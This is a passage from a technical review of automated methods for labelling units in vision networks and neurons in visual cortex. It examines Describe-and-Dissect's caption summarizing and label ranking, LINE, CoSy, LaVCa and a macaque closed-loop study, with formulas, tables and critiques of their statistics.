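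An easier remedy is to list bad answers in the prompt. Hoang and colleagues did this after GPT-4V produced answers about "a variety of objects in different settings", and they found that it reduced such answers to some extent. Their labels still tend to be broad. The final-layer units for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads were all labelled "sharks", and the unit for Komodo dragons was labelled "reptiles". GPT-4V worked directly from the images, so turning images into captions can't be the only cause of generic labels. *LaVCa* instead extracts keywords from the captions before composing a description.

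Broader labels are sometimes better. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) worry that existing methods produce labels that are too specific, so *LINE* adds a step to generalise them. It keeps a scoreboard of concepts, each scored by the unit's average activation on five synthetic images. A language model proposes new concepts from the scoreboard, for instance "red fruit" after "strawberry" and "cherry". After ten rounds, the model combines the top three concepts into a broader one, which is scored in the same way and becomes the final label only if its score is the highest. The summarizer in Describe-and-Dissect has no activation scores to show whether a broader word fits the unit better.

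A summarizer can also report a common theme when there isn't one. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, gave five language models sets of two to ten news articles or conversations and asked for summaries on particular topics. In one test the documents contained nothing on the topic, and the models had instructions to reply "No insights found" in that case. GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. The models did this more often as the number of documents rose.

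Describe-and-Dissect doesn't give GPT-3.5 Turbo the option of replying that the captions have nothing in common, so an unintelligible unit gets a label that looks like any other. SASC has the same weakness, because its prompt ends partway through a sentence that names the common theme, and the model has to finish the sentence.

When Belem and colleagues asked only for shared content, the summaries got shorter, but the share of unsupported content rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. In a manual check of pairs of news articles, most of the errors under this instruction were points that appeared in only one of the two, and outright fabrications were rare. A summarizer is thus more likely to present a detail from one caption as common to all than to make something up. This matches another failure that Bai and colleagues report, in which the label for neuron 106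 in layer 3 focused on one specific element of the exemplars.

The error rates probably don't apply to captions. The documents averaged about 750 words and the summaries were bulleted lists, whereas Describe-and-Dissect condenses single sentences into a phrase. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Still, Lad and colleagues justify their pipeline partly by describing language models as reliable at finding patterns across many texts, which seems too confident for the kind of model Describe-and-Dissect uses.

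### Different labels from the same captions

Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, so the same captions can produce different labels on different runs. Bai and colleagues mention this when discussing two experiments on the satellite-image network, in which they removed the units whose labels resembled no other unit's label. They removed 59.0% of the fourth layer's units in one experiment and 50.8% in the other, while the percentages for the other four layers were identical or nearly so. They describe the variation as slight, which is fair for most of the network, but a difference of about eight percentage points in one layer could change the conclusions of a study that counts units by label.

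Turning off the summarizer's randomness would make the labels repeatable. But if the five candidates come from repeated calls, they would all be identical, and the ranking stage would have nothing to choose from. Keeping the randomness would instead allow the spread of the candidates to serve as a rough measure of confidence. The closer the five are in meaning, the more likely it is that the captions support a single reading. Agreement alone isn't proof, since the candidates could all be versions of a phrase as vague as "patterned items".

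## Ranking candidate labels against activations

In its ranking stage, Describe-and-Dissect tests five candidate labels on synthetic images from outside the probe set, because the labels can agree with one another and still all describe the background of the exemplars.

### The scoring formula

With the settings that Bai and colleagues use, the stage runs as follows.

1. Stable Diffusion generates ten images for each of the five candidates.
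2. The network processes all 50 images, and the spatial mean of the unit's activation map gives each image one number.
3. The pipeline sorts the 50 images by that number. Rank 1 goes to the strongest activation and rank 50 to the weakest.
4. For each candidate, the pipeline takes the five best ranks among its ten images, squares them and averages the squares. A low average is good.
5. The pipeline sorts the candidates by this average, which gives each one a place from 1 to 5.
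6. CLIP turns the exemplars and the candidate's synthetic images into vectors. The pipeline averages the cosine similarity over every pair of one exemplar and one synthetic image.
7. The score is five minus the candidate's place, multiplied by that similarity. The highest score wins.

If $r_{j1}, \dots, r_{j5}$ are the five best ranks of candidate $j$, $p_j$ is its place and $s_j$ its average similarity to the exemplars, then

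$$m_j = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} r_{ji}^2, \qquad \text{score}_j = (5 - p_j)\, s_j,$$

where $p_j$ comes from sorting the candidates by $m_j$. The multipliers are therefore 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the candidate in last place can't win however closely its pictures resemble the exemplars.

Bai and colleagues use only the five best ranks so that a few bad images don't rule out a good label. They square the ranks to spread the candidates further apart.

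The similarity term can overturn the order that the activations give, as this example with invented numbers shows.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Five best ranks | 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| Mean of the squares | 22 | 55 |
| Place | 1 | 2 |
| Multiplier | 4 | 3 |
| Similarity to the exemplars | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Score | 2.40 | 2.46 |

B becomes the label, although A's images activate the unit more strongly. The second-ranked candidate is chosen whenever its similarity is more than 4/3 of the first-ranked candidate's, which here means above 0.80. The multiplier depends on rank, not on the size of the gap in activation, so B's would be the same with a mean square of 23 or 400, as long as B stayed second.

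Such reversals are probably uncommon. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, a framework for grading unit labels, measured how closely generated images resemble photographs of the same ImageNet class. The average CLIP similarity was 0.72 with their best prompt and 0.64 when the prompt asked for a painting, so even a large change of style lowered the similarity by only 0.08. If the second-place candidate has a similarity of 0.72, the leader loses first place only if its own similarity falls below 0.54. They used a slightly different version of CLIP, so these figures are only a guide.

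When a reversal does happen, it doesn't obviously improve the label. Bai and colleagues note that image similarity alone ignores how strongly the new pictures activate the unit, so they use it only as a supplement. Similarity may protect against odd pictures that activate the unit for reasons unrelated to the label. But the new pictures are meant to separate what triggers the unit from what merely appears alongside it in the probe set, and similarity to the exemplars favors pictures that also contain those accompanying things. If every exemplar of the shark unit shows blue water, the water makes pictures for "Ocean Wildlife" more similar to the exemplars.

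### How much the ranking stage helps

To measure how much ranking contributes, Bai and colleagues took 50 random units from each of ResNet-50's four intermediate layers. People rated the full pipeline's label and the summarizer's first candidate, which the pipeline would return without ranking. Each unit had two ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
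| First candidate, no ranking | 3.54 | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.02 | 3.84 |
| Full pipeline | 3.54 | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.13 | 3.97 |

Ranking gives an overall gain of 0.13 points, with no gain in layer 1. In one of the clearer improvements, it replaced the label "Visual Elements" with "colorful festive settings" for unit 312 in layer 2.

The table gives no margins of error, but a larger study in the same paper allows a rough estimate. In that study, 1,744 valid ratings by paid crowd workers gave the ResNet-50 labels a mean of 4.15 with a margin of 0.022. If that margin is a standard error, individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.9, and the difference between two averages of 400 ratings has a standard error of about 0.06. The overall gain is about twice that, so the benefit is probably real but small. For a single layer, with 100 ratings per average, the standard error is about 0.13, and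 the gain of 0.24 in layer 3 is less than twice that. These standard errors would be smaller if the same people rated both labels.

Ratings of this kind also don't measure how well the stage serves its main purpose. The crowd workers judged whether a label fitted a unit's ten most activating images, and the raters in the smaller test probably did the same. "Swimming Shark" and "Blue Water" both fit ten pictures of sharks in blue water, so a rater has no reason to prefer the right one. Kopf and colleagues object to human studies in general because they check a label against the top images and not against what the unit does. The small gain in ratings could therefore accompany a larger gain in accuracy, or none.

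The same problem makes it hard to choose between scoring formulas. Bai and colleagues compared three in a separate experiment with volunteers, who didn't know which formula had produced which label. Removing the units that raters found uninterpretable left 276 ratings.

| Rule | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten ranks | 3.95 | 3.92 | 4.14 | 3.82 | 3.95 |
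| Five best ranks, squared | 3.73 | 3.91 | 4.23 | 3.80 | 3.91 |
| Five best ranks, squared, with similarity | 3.77 | 3.94 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.93 |

They conclude that the method doesn't depend on the formula. The plain average scored 0.02 higher than the formula they adopted, but that gap isn't meaningful with so few ratings. The adopted formula scored 3.78 in layer 4 here and 4.13 in the earlier test. This 0.35 difference is presumably due to different units and raters, but it is larger than any gain from the ranking stage.

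### What ranking cannot fix

Ranks only compare the 50 synthetic images with one another, so one image always has rank 1, even if the unit barely responds to any of them. If all five candidates are wrong, the stage still returns one of them, and the output looks the same as a correct label. A simple check would be to compare the unit's activations on the winning candidate's images with its activations on the probe set, which the pipeline has already recorded. Lad and colleagues do something similar for macaque neurons by finding where the response to generated images falls among the predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs.

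The ranking stage also cannot recover a concept that the summarizer never proposed. LINE avoids this limit by having its language model keep proposing new concepts. The search starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that best match the unit and five chosen at random. In one example from Zaigrajew and colleagues, "pool table" was an early label for a unit, but later rounds showed that "weightlifting" activated it more strongly. They report that on average 25% of the concepts LINE found were missing from predefined vocabularies.

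Both systems depend on the image generator, which draws some labels badly. Kopf and colleagues warn that text-to-image models can struggle with highly abstract labels such as "white objects". Labels for low-level properties are clearly at risk too. A generator prompted with "diagonal stripes" might produce a person in a striped shirt, with stripes running in several directions. A correct label for an early-layer unit could then rank below a wrong one that names an easily drawn object with the right texture.

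This might be why ranking brought no improvement in layer 1. Bai and colleagues suggest instead that layer 1 detects a limited range of low-level concepts, so the five candidates are much alike and it hardly matters which one is chosen. Their ratings fit either explanation. Measuring how similar the five candidates are in each layer would help decide between the explanations.

Because the formula uses only the five best ranks, it can also give good scores to labels that are too broad. Suppose a unit responds to sharks and one candidate label is "Large Fish". Five of the label's pictures show sharks and take ranks 1 to 5, while the other five show tuna and take ranks 46 to 50. The mean square of the five best ranks is 11, the lowest possible value, so "Large Fish" takes first place. The average of all ten ranks is 25.5, the same as would be expected from a random set of images.

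A label that is too narrow can score well under any of the three formulas. If a unit that responds to all sharks is labelled "great white shark", every picture of a great white shark should excite it, and no step checks whether other sharks do too.

### Whether synthetic images are a fair test

A network trained on photographs may respond differently to a generated image of the same thing, in which case the ranking partly depends on the image generator. Bai and colleagues accept that their synthetic images may fall outside the training distribution, but argue that an explanation should cover the network's behaviour on all inputs. A unit labelled "car" should activate on all kinds of cars, and if it doesn't, a more specific label would be better.

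The reply works if the generated cars are merely unusual, such as a model nobody has ever built. It works less well if they lack some fine texture that the unit depends on. By the reply's logic, the right label would then be something like "cars with the texture of a photograph". The summarizer is very unlikely to propose that, so the ranking stage would instead choose whichever other candidate scores better on generated images, perhaps "wheels" or "parking lot". Most people who label units also want to know how the network handles photographs, and its behaviour on generated images matters less to them.

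The objection is also limited, because the score only compares candidates with each other. If every synthetic image excited the unit 20% less than a photograph would, all 50 ranks would stay the same. The ranking goes wrong only if generating the images lowers the unit's activation more for some candidates than for others.

Kopf and colleagues found that generated images and photographs activated output units to a similar degree. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet, they chose 50 classes at random and compared how strongly each class's output unit responded to 50 generated images and to photographs of that class. The generated images activated the units slightly more, but the difference was within one standard deviation of zero. Output units are an easy case, though, because training pushes them to respond to anything that looks like their class.

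A hidden layer gave a different result. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) studied a layer of 64 units near the end of a scene classifier. They generated two kinds of counterpart to 793 photographs, one using only a text prompt with the scene type and the objects in the photograph, and the other by altering the photograph while keeping its layout. For units whose concept matched an object in the photograph, the photograph produced the higher activation in 66% of comparisons with the text-only images and in 74% of comparisons with the altered photographs. Blurring and JPEG compression didn't fully account for the differences, and another generator, FLUX.1, gave comparable results.

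Sen Sarma and colleagues also report much larger figures, 96% and 92%, for units that were already close to their maximum on the photograph. Those figures overstate the effect, because a unit near its maximum on one image will respond less to almost any other image, including a second photograph of the same kind of scene. The 66% figure is more informative, but they don't compare it with a second photograph either, and some of the gap may come from objects the generator left out.

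The other 34% of comparisons matter as much for the ranking stage, because in those the text-only image excited the unit more. The effect of generation therefore varies, at least from one image to the next. Averaging over several images per candidate should remove some of this variation, but not a bias against a whole type of label, such as textures.

A newer image generator may not help. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports the accuracy of classifiers trained on generated images and tested on new generated images and on photographs. Training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave 79.6% on generated images and 45.5% on photographs, while training on images from the newer Flux-dev gave 95.5% and 19.3%. A classifier trained on photographs scored 73.0% on photographs. The likely reason is that generated classes are easier to tell apart than real ones. These results are for whole classifiers,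 not single units, but they suggest that better-looking images can be less like the photographs a network was trained on.

### Grading a finished label

CoSy also draws a label and measures the unit's response, but it compares the response with photographs instead of with rival labels. The unit of comparison is one label from any method. A text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion XL, generates 50 images of it. The network processes these images and a control set of photographs, usually the validation images of the dataset it was trained on. Two formulas then compare the two groups of activations, $A_1$ for the synthetic images and $A_0$ for the controls:

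$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}, \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean}(A_1) - \text{mean}(A_0)}{\text{sd}(A_0)}.$$

AUC is the chance that a random synthetic image activates the unit more than a random control image. It is 1 if every synthetic image activates the unit more than every control, and about 0.5 if the label is unrelated to the unit. MAD, the mean activation difference, is the gap between the mean activations for synthetic and control images, measured in standard deviations of the control activations, so it also reflects how strongly the unit responds.

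Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output units, where the correct label is the class name. Across four networks, correct labels averaged an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for correct labels and close to zero for random ones. In a test on six classes, changing the generator's random seed barely changed AUC.

Describe-and-Dissect could use a score of this kind to detect when all five candidates are wrong, by setting a minimum AUC and leaving a unit unlabelled if no candidate reaches it. But a low score can mean either that the label is wrong or that the images drawn from it are bad. Kopf and colleagues suspect that bad images account for much of MILAN's poor result. They add that difficulty in drawing an abstract label also counts against the label, since explanations should be easy for people to understand. This argument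 fails for their own example, "white objects", which anyone can understand.

CoSy should be stricter about broad labels than using the five best ranks, because it counts all 50 images. If half the images for "Large Fish" activate the unit more than every control image and the other half do no better than chance, AUC is 0.75. But this relies on the generator drawing varied fish. Kopf and colleagues generated images for "ladybug" and "pug", and for each broader category above them, up to "entity". The images for broad words were no more varied than those for specific ones. The test is small, with only two starting words, but it suggests that a broad label can pass if the example the generator usually draws suits the unit.

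AUC also stops distinguishing between labels once nearly all synthetic images beat nearly all controls. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that this happens often, so LINE uses the plain average activation to choose labels. They then used CoSy to compare LINE with other methods. For 100 units near the end of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average AUC was 0.97 for LINE, 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.85 for Describe-and-Dissect. (Their results for Describe-and-Dissect on transformer networks suffer from a bug in its original code.)

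LINE has an advantage on CoSy because it picks labels by the unit's activation on generated images, and CoSy grades them in much the same way. Zaigrajew and colleagues used a measure that needs no generated images. They correlated each unit's activations with how well the images matched its label according to SigLIP, an image-text model. The results were more mixed, with LINE ahead on the two ResNets trained on ImageNet and Describe-and-Dissect ahead on the two trained on Places365, a dataset of scene images. All the correlations were below 0.1 and varied widely between units, so neither lead is reliable.

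Neither CoSy nor the ranking stage solves the problem of narrow labels, because both generate only images that match the label. They measure something close to precision (the share of matching images that excite the unit), but not recall (the share of exciting images that the label covers). *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests many scores by removing some of a concept's images, or adding images that don't belong to it, and recording how often the score drops. Across six settings, precision dropped at least 98% of the time when images were added, but only 38% to 49% of the time when images were removed. Recall had the opposite weakness, and never dropped when images were added.

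Measuring a label's recall requires images chosen by activation rather than by the label. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, use up to 100 held-out images that activate a feature and 100 that don't. GPT-4.1 judges whether each image fits the label, and they compare its answers with the activations. For a feature that responds to sharks in general, the label "great white shark" would lose recall because it misses other sharks. Their features are mostly combinations of units, but the method would work for single units. It also avoids the image generator, but it needs a model that can recognise the property in the label. For textures and angles, that may be no easier than generating them.

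Meissen and colleagues also tested whether synthetic images help a model write labels. They generated pairs of images that differed only in the feature and compared them with ordinary contrasting images. The pairs raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 65.9% to 67.2% on faces, but lowered it from 68.4% to 60.5% on tissue samples and from 69.6% to 65.2% on satellite images. They attribute this to the kind of concept involved, since a generator can remove a pair of glasses without changing the face but must replace the whole picture to remove open water from a satellite image.

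## How much each conversion loses, measured in visual cortex

Describe-and-Dissect converts images into captions, captions into labels, and labels back into images. Bai and colleagues tried other models for these conversions, but they didn't measure how much information about what excites a unit each one loses. Two studies of visual cortex measured this loss at least in part, for voxels and neurons rather than artificial units.

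### From a voxel to a sentence

LaVCa uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public set of fMRI recordings from people who looked at photographs in the scanner. Matsuyama and colleagues use data from the four participants who completed every session, each of whom saw 10,000 photographs three times. For each person, they fit a model of each voxel on up to 9,000 photographs and test the captions on the other 1,000.

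1. CLIP turns each photograph into a vector of 512 numbers. A linear regression finds the weights $W$ that best predict the voxel's response from that vector.
2. The same weights give a predicted response to each of 1.7 million photographs from another collection, OpenImages. The 50 with the highest predictions become the exemplars.
3. MiniCPM-V, an openly available model that accepts images, captions each exemplar. Its whole prompt is "Describe the image briefly."
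4. GPT-4o, the summarizer, reads the 50 captions and lists five concepts that are likely to be true of the group. A filter then drops any keyword whose CLIP vector fits the voxel's weights poorly.
5. A program called the Sentence Composer, borrowed from an earlier captioning system, builds a sentence from the remaining keywords by inserting and replacing words.

The Sentence Composer scores each candidate word $w$ by

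$$S(w) = 0.2\,\log P(w) + 0.2\,\overline{\text{sim}}(w, \text{captions}) + 1.2\,\text{sim}(w, W),$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability of the word in that position, the middle term is its average CLIP similarity to the exemplars' captions, and the last term is its similarity to the voxel's weights. The voxel therefore influences the text twice after GPT-4o has finished, once through the filter and once through the choice of words. Describe-and-Dissect has only its ranking stage for this.

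*BrainSCUBA* (Luo, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) is the earlier method used as the main comparison. It starts from similar voxel weights and blends the CLIP vectors of a large image collection into one vector, in which the images closest to the voxel's weights count most. A text decoder then turns that vector into a caption. LaVCa instead captions individual photographs first and then condenses the captions.

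### How well the sentences predict responses

A good caption for a voxel should resemble the captions of photographs that excite the voxel and differ from those of photographs that don't. Matsuyama and colleagues test this with photographs from MS COCO, which were captioned by crowd workers. They use a text model to measure the similarity between the voxel's caption and each photograph's caption, and treat that similarity as the predicted response. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and measured responses. It is 1 if the caption puts the photographs in the right order and about 0 if the caption is unrelated to the voxel.

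The table gives this score for the 5,000 voxels per participant that did best on the training photographs.

| Description of the voxel | Participant 1 | Mean of four participants |
|---|---|---|
| LaVCa (five keywords, composed into a sentence) | 0.246 | 0.264 |
| One keyword, expanded by the Sentence Composer | 0.237 | 0.253 |
| Five keywords, no Sentence Composer | 0.230 | 0.252 |
| One keyword alone | 0.205 | 0.228 |
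| BrainSCUBA | 0.207 | 0.226 |
| Caption of the top image alone | 0.202 | 0.224 |
| LaVCa's captions, shuffled among voxels | 0.007 | 0.036 |

A caption of the single best image or a single keyword does about as well as BrainSCUBA. Using all 50 exemplars raises the mean score from 0.224 to 0.264, or about 18%. This is a useful measure of what summarizing adds, since a pipeline without a summarizer would return the top caption.

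The two middle rows show that some of LaVCa's gain comes from a search guided by the voxel, not from GPT-4o's summary of the captions. With a single keyword, the Sentence Composer raises the score from 0.228 to 0.253, as much as four additional keywords do. It can add words that no keyword contained, and it favours those that fit the voxel's weights.

One weakness of the comparison with BrainSCUBA is that Matsuyama and colleagues wrote their own version of it, because the original code was not public when they began in January 2025. Their version searches 1.7 million images instead of the original's 2 million, and it fits the voxel weights by a different procedure. But they tried five settings of the parameter that controls how strongly the closest images dominate the blend, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

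To check whether LaVCa's lead came from better phrasing, they had an image generator draw each voxel's caption, then measured the similarity between that picture and each test photograph instead of the similarity between texts. LaVCa scored 0.213 for participant 1 and BrainSCUBA 0.188. LaVCa's lead was smaller than in the text comparison, but it still led for all four participants.

### What a short sentence keeps

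The regression model that selects the exemplars predicts the same voxels' responses with an average correlation of 0.504. LaVCa's sentences reach 0.264, so the correlation falls by about half between the regression and the final sentence. Some loss is unavoidable, because the regression has 512 fitted numbers per voxel and the sentence has about 12 words.

But the scoring method causes some of the loss. It compares the voxel's description only with a crowd worker's caption of the test photograph, and those captions average 11 words. If a voxel responds to round shapes in a photograph whose caption mentions only a man and a dog, even a perfect description of the voxel will predict its response badly.

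Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) show more clearly how much the choice of captions matters. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, they predicted voxel responses to 906 photographs that all eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset had seen. They used six kinds of captions, one from MS COCO and five from vision-language models. Of the six kinds, the MS COCO captions predicted responses worst in the areas selective for faces, bodies and places. In place-selective areas their estimated correlation was 0.32, against 0.36 for captions from the model Molmo, which average 37 words. The gap closed when they averaged all five MS COCO captions of each photograph, so a single crowd-written caption seems to be a noisy description of its picture.

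A difference of 0.04 is much too small to explain the gap between 0.264 and 0.504. Bavaresco and colleagues also fitted a regression from the captions to each voxel, which can learn how to weight whatever the captions contain. LaVCa's score uses the similarity between two texts, with nothing fitted, and this probably lowers the score more than the quality of the test captions does.

Matsuyama and colleagues also tried joining the captions of the top images end to end instead of summarizing them. The score rises as they add captions, up to about ten, or roughly 100 words in total. LaVCa reaches a comparable score with 12 words, so for these voxels, condensing the captions into a sentence loses almost nothing as measured by this score.

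The sentence can be short but still hard to read. For one voxel in a face-selective area, LaVCa produced "Car boot handbag baked in good polka dot patterned bicycle dessert." This scored 0.064, while the top image's caption, a plain description of a white bike leaning against a brick wall, scored 0.015. A sentence scores well when its words are near the right photographs in the text model's vector space, even if a reader learns little from it about what the voxel does.

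### Changing the captioner and the summarizer

The appendix of LaVCa repeats the experiment with one component changed at a time. The table shows the mean over the four participants.

| Change to LaVCa | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.264 |
| BLIP as captioner in place of MiniCPM-V | 0.261 |
| Llama 3.1 70B as summarizer in place of GPT-4o | 0.258 |
| A parser that picks words out of the captions, in place of GPT-4o | 0.255 |
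| 5 exemplars instead of 50 | 0.255 |
| 100 exemplars instead of 50 | 0.262 |
| 10 keywords instead of 5 | 0.257 |

No change lowers the score by more than 0.01. Matsuyama and colleagues conclude that the method works with simpler captioners and that better models should still improve it. Both conclusions fit the numbers, though the possible improvement looks small. The parser's result is the most surprising, since it reaches 97% of GPT-4o's score without any reasoning about what the captions have in common.

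The filter and the Sentence Composer may hide differences between the models. If the parser returns "fence" for a voxel that prefers faces, the filter can remove the word and the Sentence Composer can add a better one. Describe-and-Dissect can't repair its candidates this way, so the results don't show that its summarizer is equally replaceable.

The score also misses much of what a better captioner would add. If MiniCPM-V's caption mentions that a surface is rough and BLIP's doesn't, the score can rise only if the crowd workers also mentioned roughness. The near-tie between the two captioners is therefore good evidence that they describe objects and scenes about equally well, but weak evidence that they do so for texture or layout.

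Replacing the regression model has a far larger effect. Matsuyama and colleagues chose exemplars by the voxel's measured responses and used the exemplars' MS COCO captions directly. The score fell from 0.306 to 0.276 for participant 5 and from 0.218 to 0.094 for participant 7. They attribute the drop to noise in the recordings, which the regression smooths out. But this version also had no voxel weights for the filter and the Sentence Composer, and it chose from thousands of photographs instead of 1.7 million, so the test can't separate these causes. An artificial unit has no recording noise, so this step is easier in a vision network than in a brain.

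### Faces, and voxels with several concepts

Captions of voxels in face-selective areas score lower than those in place-selective areas, with averages of 0.095 in the occipital face area and 0.213 in the parahippocampal place area. Matsuyama and colleagues suspect the captioner is responsible, because brief captions mention a "face" or a "person" but often leave out the eyes and nose, so the summarizer has no local details to find. The missing animal ears in Describe-and-Dissect are the same failure, and here neuroscientists already know roughly what these areas respond to.

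A longer prompt might help, but they didn't test one. Noisy data may be another reason for the low scores, since some areas have noisier recordings than others.

Even so, the captions in these areas give more information than which area a voxel is in. When Matsuyama and colleagues shuffled captions among the voxels of the occipital face area, the score fell from 0.095 to 0.028. Shuffling would have made little difference if every voxel there responded to faces in the same way. Some captions mention eyes, tongues or smiles, and others mention animals.

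They also report that most voxels respond to several concepts, because the nouns in one caption usually fall into several of six clusters of meaning. This is weaker evidence, since the prompt requires five *distinct* concepts for every voxel, even one with a single preference. Better evidence is that five keywords predict responses better than one, while ten do worse. A voxel also pools the activity of many neurons, so it could respond to several concepts even if no single neuron is polysemantic.

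### Dense captions for single neurons

Lad and colleagues apply the design to single neurons in two areas of the macaque visual cortex, V1 and V4. V1 is the first cortical area to process visual input, and its neurons respond mainly to edges and stripes at particular angles and scales. V4 is an intermediate area whose neurons prefer combinations of shape, colour and texture. Decades of experiments have established what V1 neurons do, so V1 serves as a check on the method.

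The recordings come from monkeys that viewed natural images, in greyscale for V1 and in colour for V4. Lad and colleagues keep only neurons whose average response correlates above 0.4 with the prediction of their digital twin. They keep 438 V1 neurons, or 84% of those recorded, and 205 V4 neurons, or 52%. The V4 results therefore cover only the more predictable half of the recorded neurons, which may also be easier to describe.

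Gemini 3.0 Pro captions the images, since Lad and colleagues expect a model to compare many captions more easily than many pictures. The prompt asks for one paragraph written "as if someone must recreate the image from your words alone", with exact shades, materials, orientations, distances and proportions, and without interpretation. LaVCa, by contrast, asks for a brief description.

The captions are checked by reconstructing the images from them. Imagen 4.0, a text-to-image model from Google, generates a new picture from each caption, and DINOv3, a vision model trained without text, measures how similar the new picture is to the original. The new pictures resembled their originals much more than they resembled random images. For example, a rainbow lorikeet kept its colours and posture, and an orange car wheel kept its colour and overall geometry.

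The test is easy to pass, however, because even the caption "a rainbow lorikeet" would produce a picture closer to the original than to a random photograph. To show that the extra detail survives, the comparison would need harder alternatives, such as other photographs of lorikeets in different poses.

Gemini then summarizes the captions of a neuron's 15 most activating images into a paragraph that Lad and colleagues call a semantic hypothesis. The paragraph covers the preferred features, the properties that can vary without weakening the response, the colours and contrast, and the feature's size and position. They prompt Gemini to use concrete visual terms, for example "a thin curved metallic edge" rather than "a tool". A paragraph has room for properties that would not fit into the five words Describe-and-Dissect allows.

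Neurons that are active enough at rest to show suppression also get a hypothesis about the 15 images that suppress them most. Lad and colleagues describe this step inconsistently. They write that Gemini looks for features that distinguish the two sets of captions, but the prompt they print contains only captions of activating images, and elsewhere they describe summarizing each set separately. If they used that prompt, the summarizer had no second set of captions to compare against.

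### Testing the hypotheses in a closed loop

Lad and colleagues test a hypothesis by having Gemini write 15 varied image descriptions that fit it and Imagen 4.0 draw one picture from each. They use the digital twin to predict the neuron's response to each picture, then rank the best response among the predicted responses to the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

Before that comparison, a search tries each picture at any rotation, with slight shifts and rescaling of up to 10%, and keeps the version with the strongest predicted response, or the weakest for suppressive hypotheses. Lad and colleagues added the search because the hypotheses usually described what a neuron prefers but often got its position, scale or orientation wrong. As a null, they ran the same search on random photographs.

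| Area and hypothesis | Threshold | Neurons tested | Pictures from the hypothesis (%) | Random photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activating | above 95th percentile | 205 | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4, activating | above 99th percentile | 205 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4, suppressing | below 5th percentile | 166 | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V4, suppressing | below 1st percentile | 166 | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| V1, activating | above 95th percentile | 438 | 96.1 | 8.1 |
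| V1, activating | above 99th percentile | 438 | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| V1, suppressing | below 5th percentile | 343 | 56.6 | 23.5 |
| V1, suppressing | below 1st percentile | 343 | 47.8 | 4.0 |

The last two columns give the percentage of neurons that reached the threshold. The gap is very wide except for suppression in V1, where the hypotheses failed for 43% of the neurons.

The null looks too low, though. The pictures from the hypothesis get 15 attempts per neuron, and only the best one counts. Each random photograph has a 5% chance of landing above the 95th percentile, so the best of 15 would get there for

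$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 54\%$$

of neurons, even without rotation. The reported 8.8% is what one might expect from a single random photograph, or from the typical one in a set.

With a chance level of at least 54%, the 96.1% for activation is still a clear success, but the 56.6% for suppression in V1 could be mostly luck. The 99th and 1st percentiles are more informative, because the best of 15 random photographs would pass them for only about 14% of neurons. Hypotheses reached the 99th percentile for activation in about 80% of neurons in both areas, and the 1st percentile for suppression in 47.8% of V1 neurons. The search over rotations would raise the chance level further, and measuring the increase would require a new run with 15 random photographs per neuron.

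Lad and colleagues speculate that suppression is weak in V1 because many different images can suppress a V1 neuron, so a single description covers only some of them. They also suggest that words and image generators handle precise angles and stripe widths badly. But they note that a badly drawn stripe should still miss what the neuron prefers and so suppress it, which would make suppression easier. The first explanation fits their results better.

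The rotation search also limits what the V1 result means. V1 neurons are sharply tuned to orientation, but the search tries every angle. A hypothesis that mentions vertical stripes would therefore pass the test for a neuron that prefers diagonal ones, as long as the stripes have about the right width and contrast. The test shows that the hypotheses capture the kind of pattern a neuron prefers, but it doesn't check orientation, the property that most distinguishes one V1 neuron from another. This gap also matters for abstract units in vision networks.

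### Similarity between neurons at each stage

The closed loop tests only the end of the pipeline. To follow the stages in between, Lad and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which compares how two kinds of data arrange the same set of items. Here the items are neurons. At each stage, a model turns the material for neuron $i$ into a vector $a_i$, such as the average DINOv3 vector of its top images or the average text vector of their captions. The similarity of two neurons in space $A$ is

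$$S^A_{ij} = \text{corr}(a_i, a_j),$$

and the alignment of two spaces $A$ and $B$ is the correlation between $S^A_{ij}$ and $S^B_{ij}$ over all pairs of neurons. An alignment of 1 would mean that neurons with similar activity always have equally similar captions, and 0 that the captions have no relation to the activity. Shuffling the neurons' labels gave alignments of at most about 0.03 in 95% of cases.

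The table shows how well each stage aligns with the population activity that the digital twin predicts for each neuron's top images.

| Stage | Vectors from | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | DINOv3 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Dense captions | Qwen3 text embeddings | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Hypotheses | Qwen3 text embeddings | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Images regenerated from the hypotheses | DINOv3 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
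| Predicted responses to the regenerated images | Digital twin | 0.49 | 0.25 |

In V4, the alignment falls when images are converted to captions and stays level when the captions are summarized into hypotheses. In V1, captioning reduces the alignment less, but summarizing cuts it by more than half.

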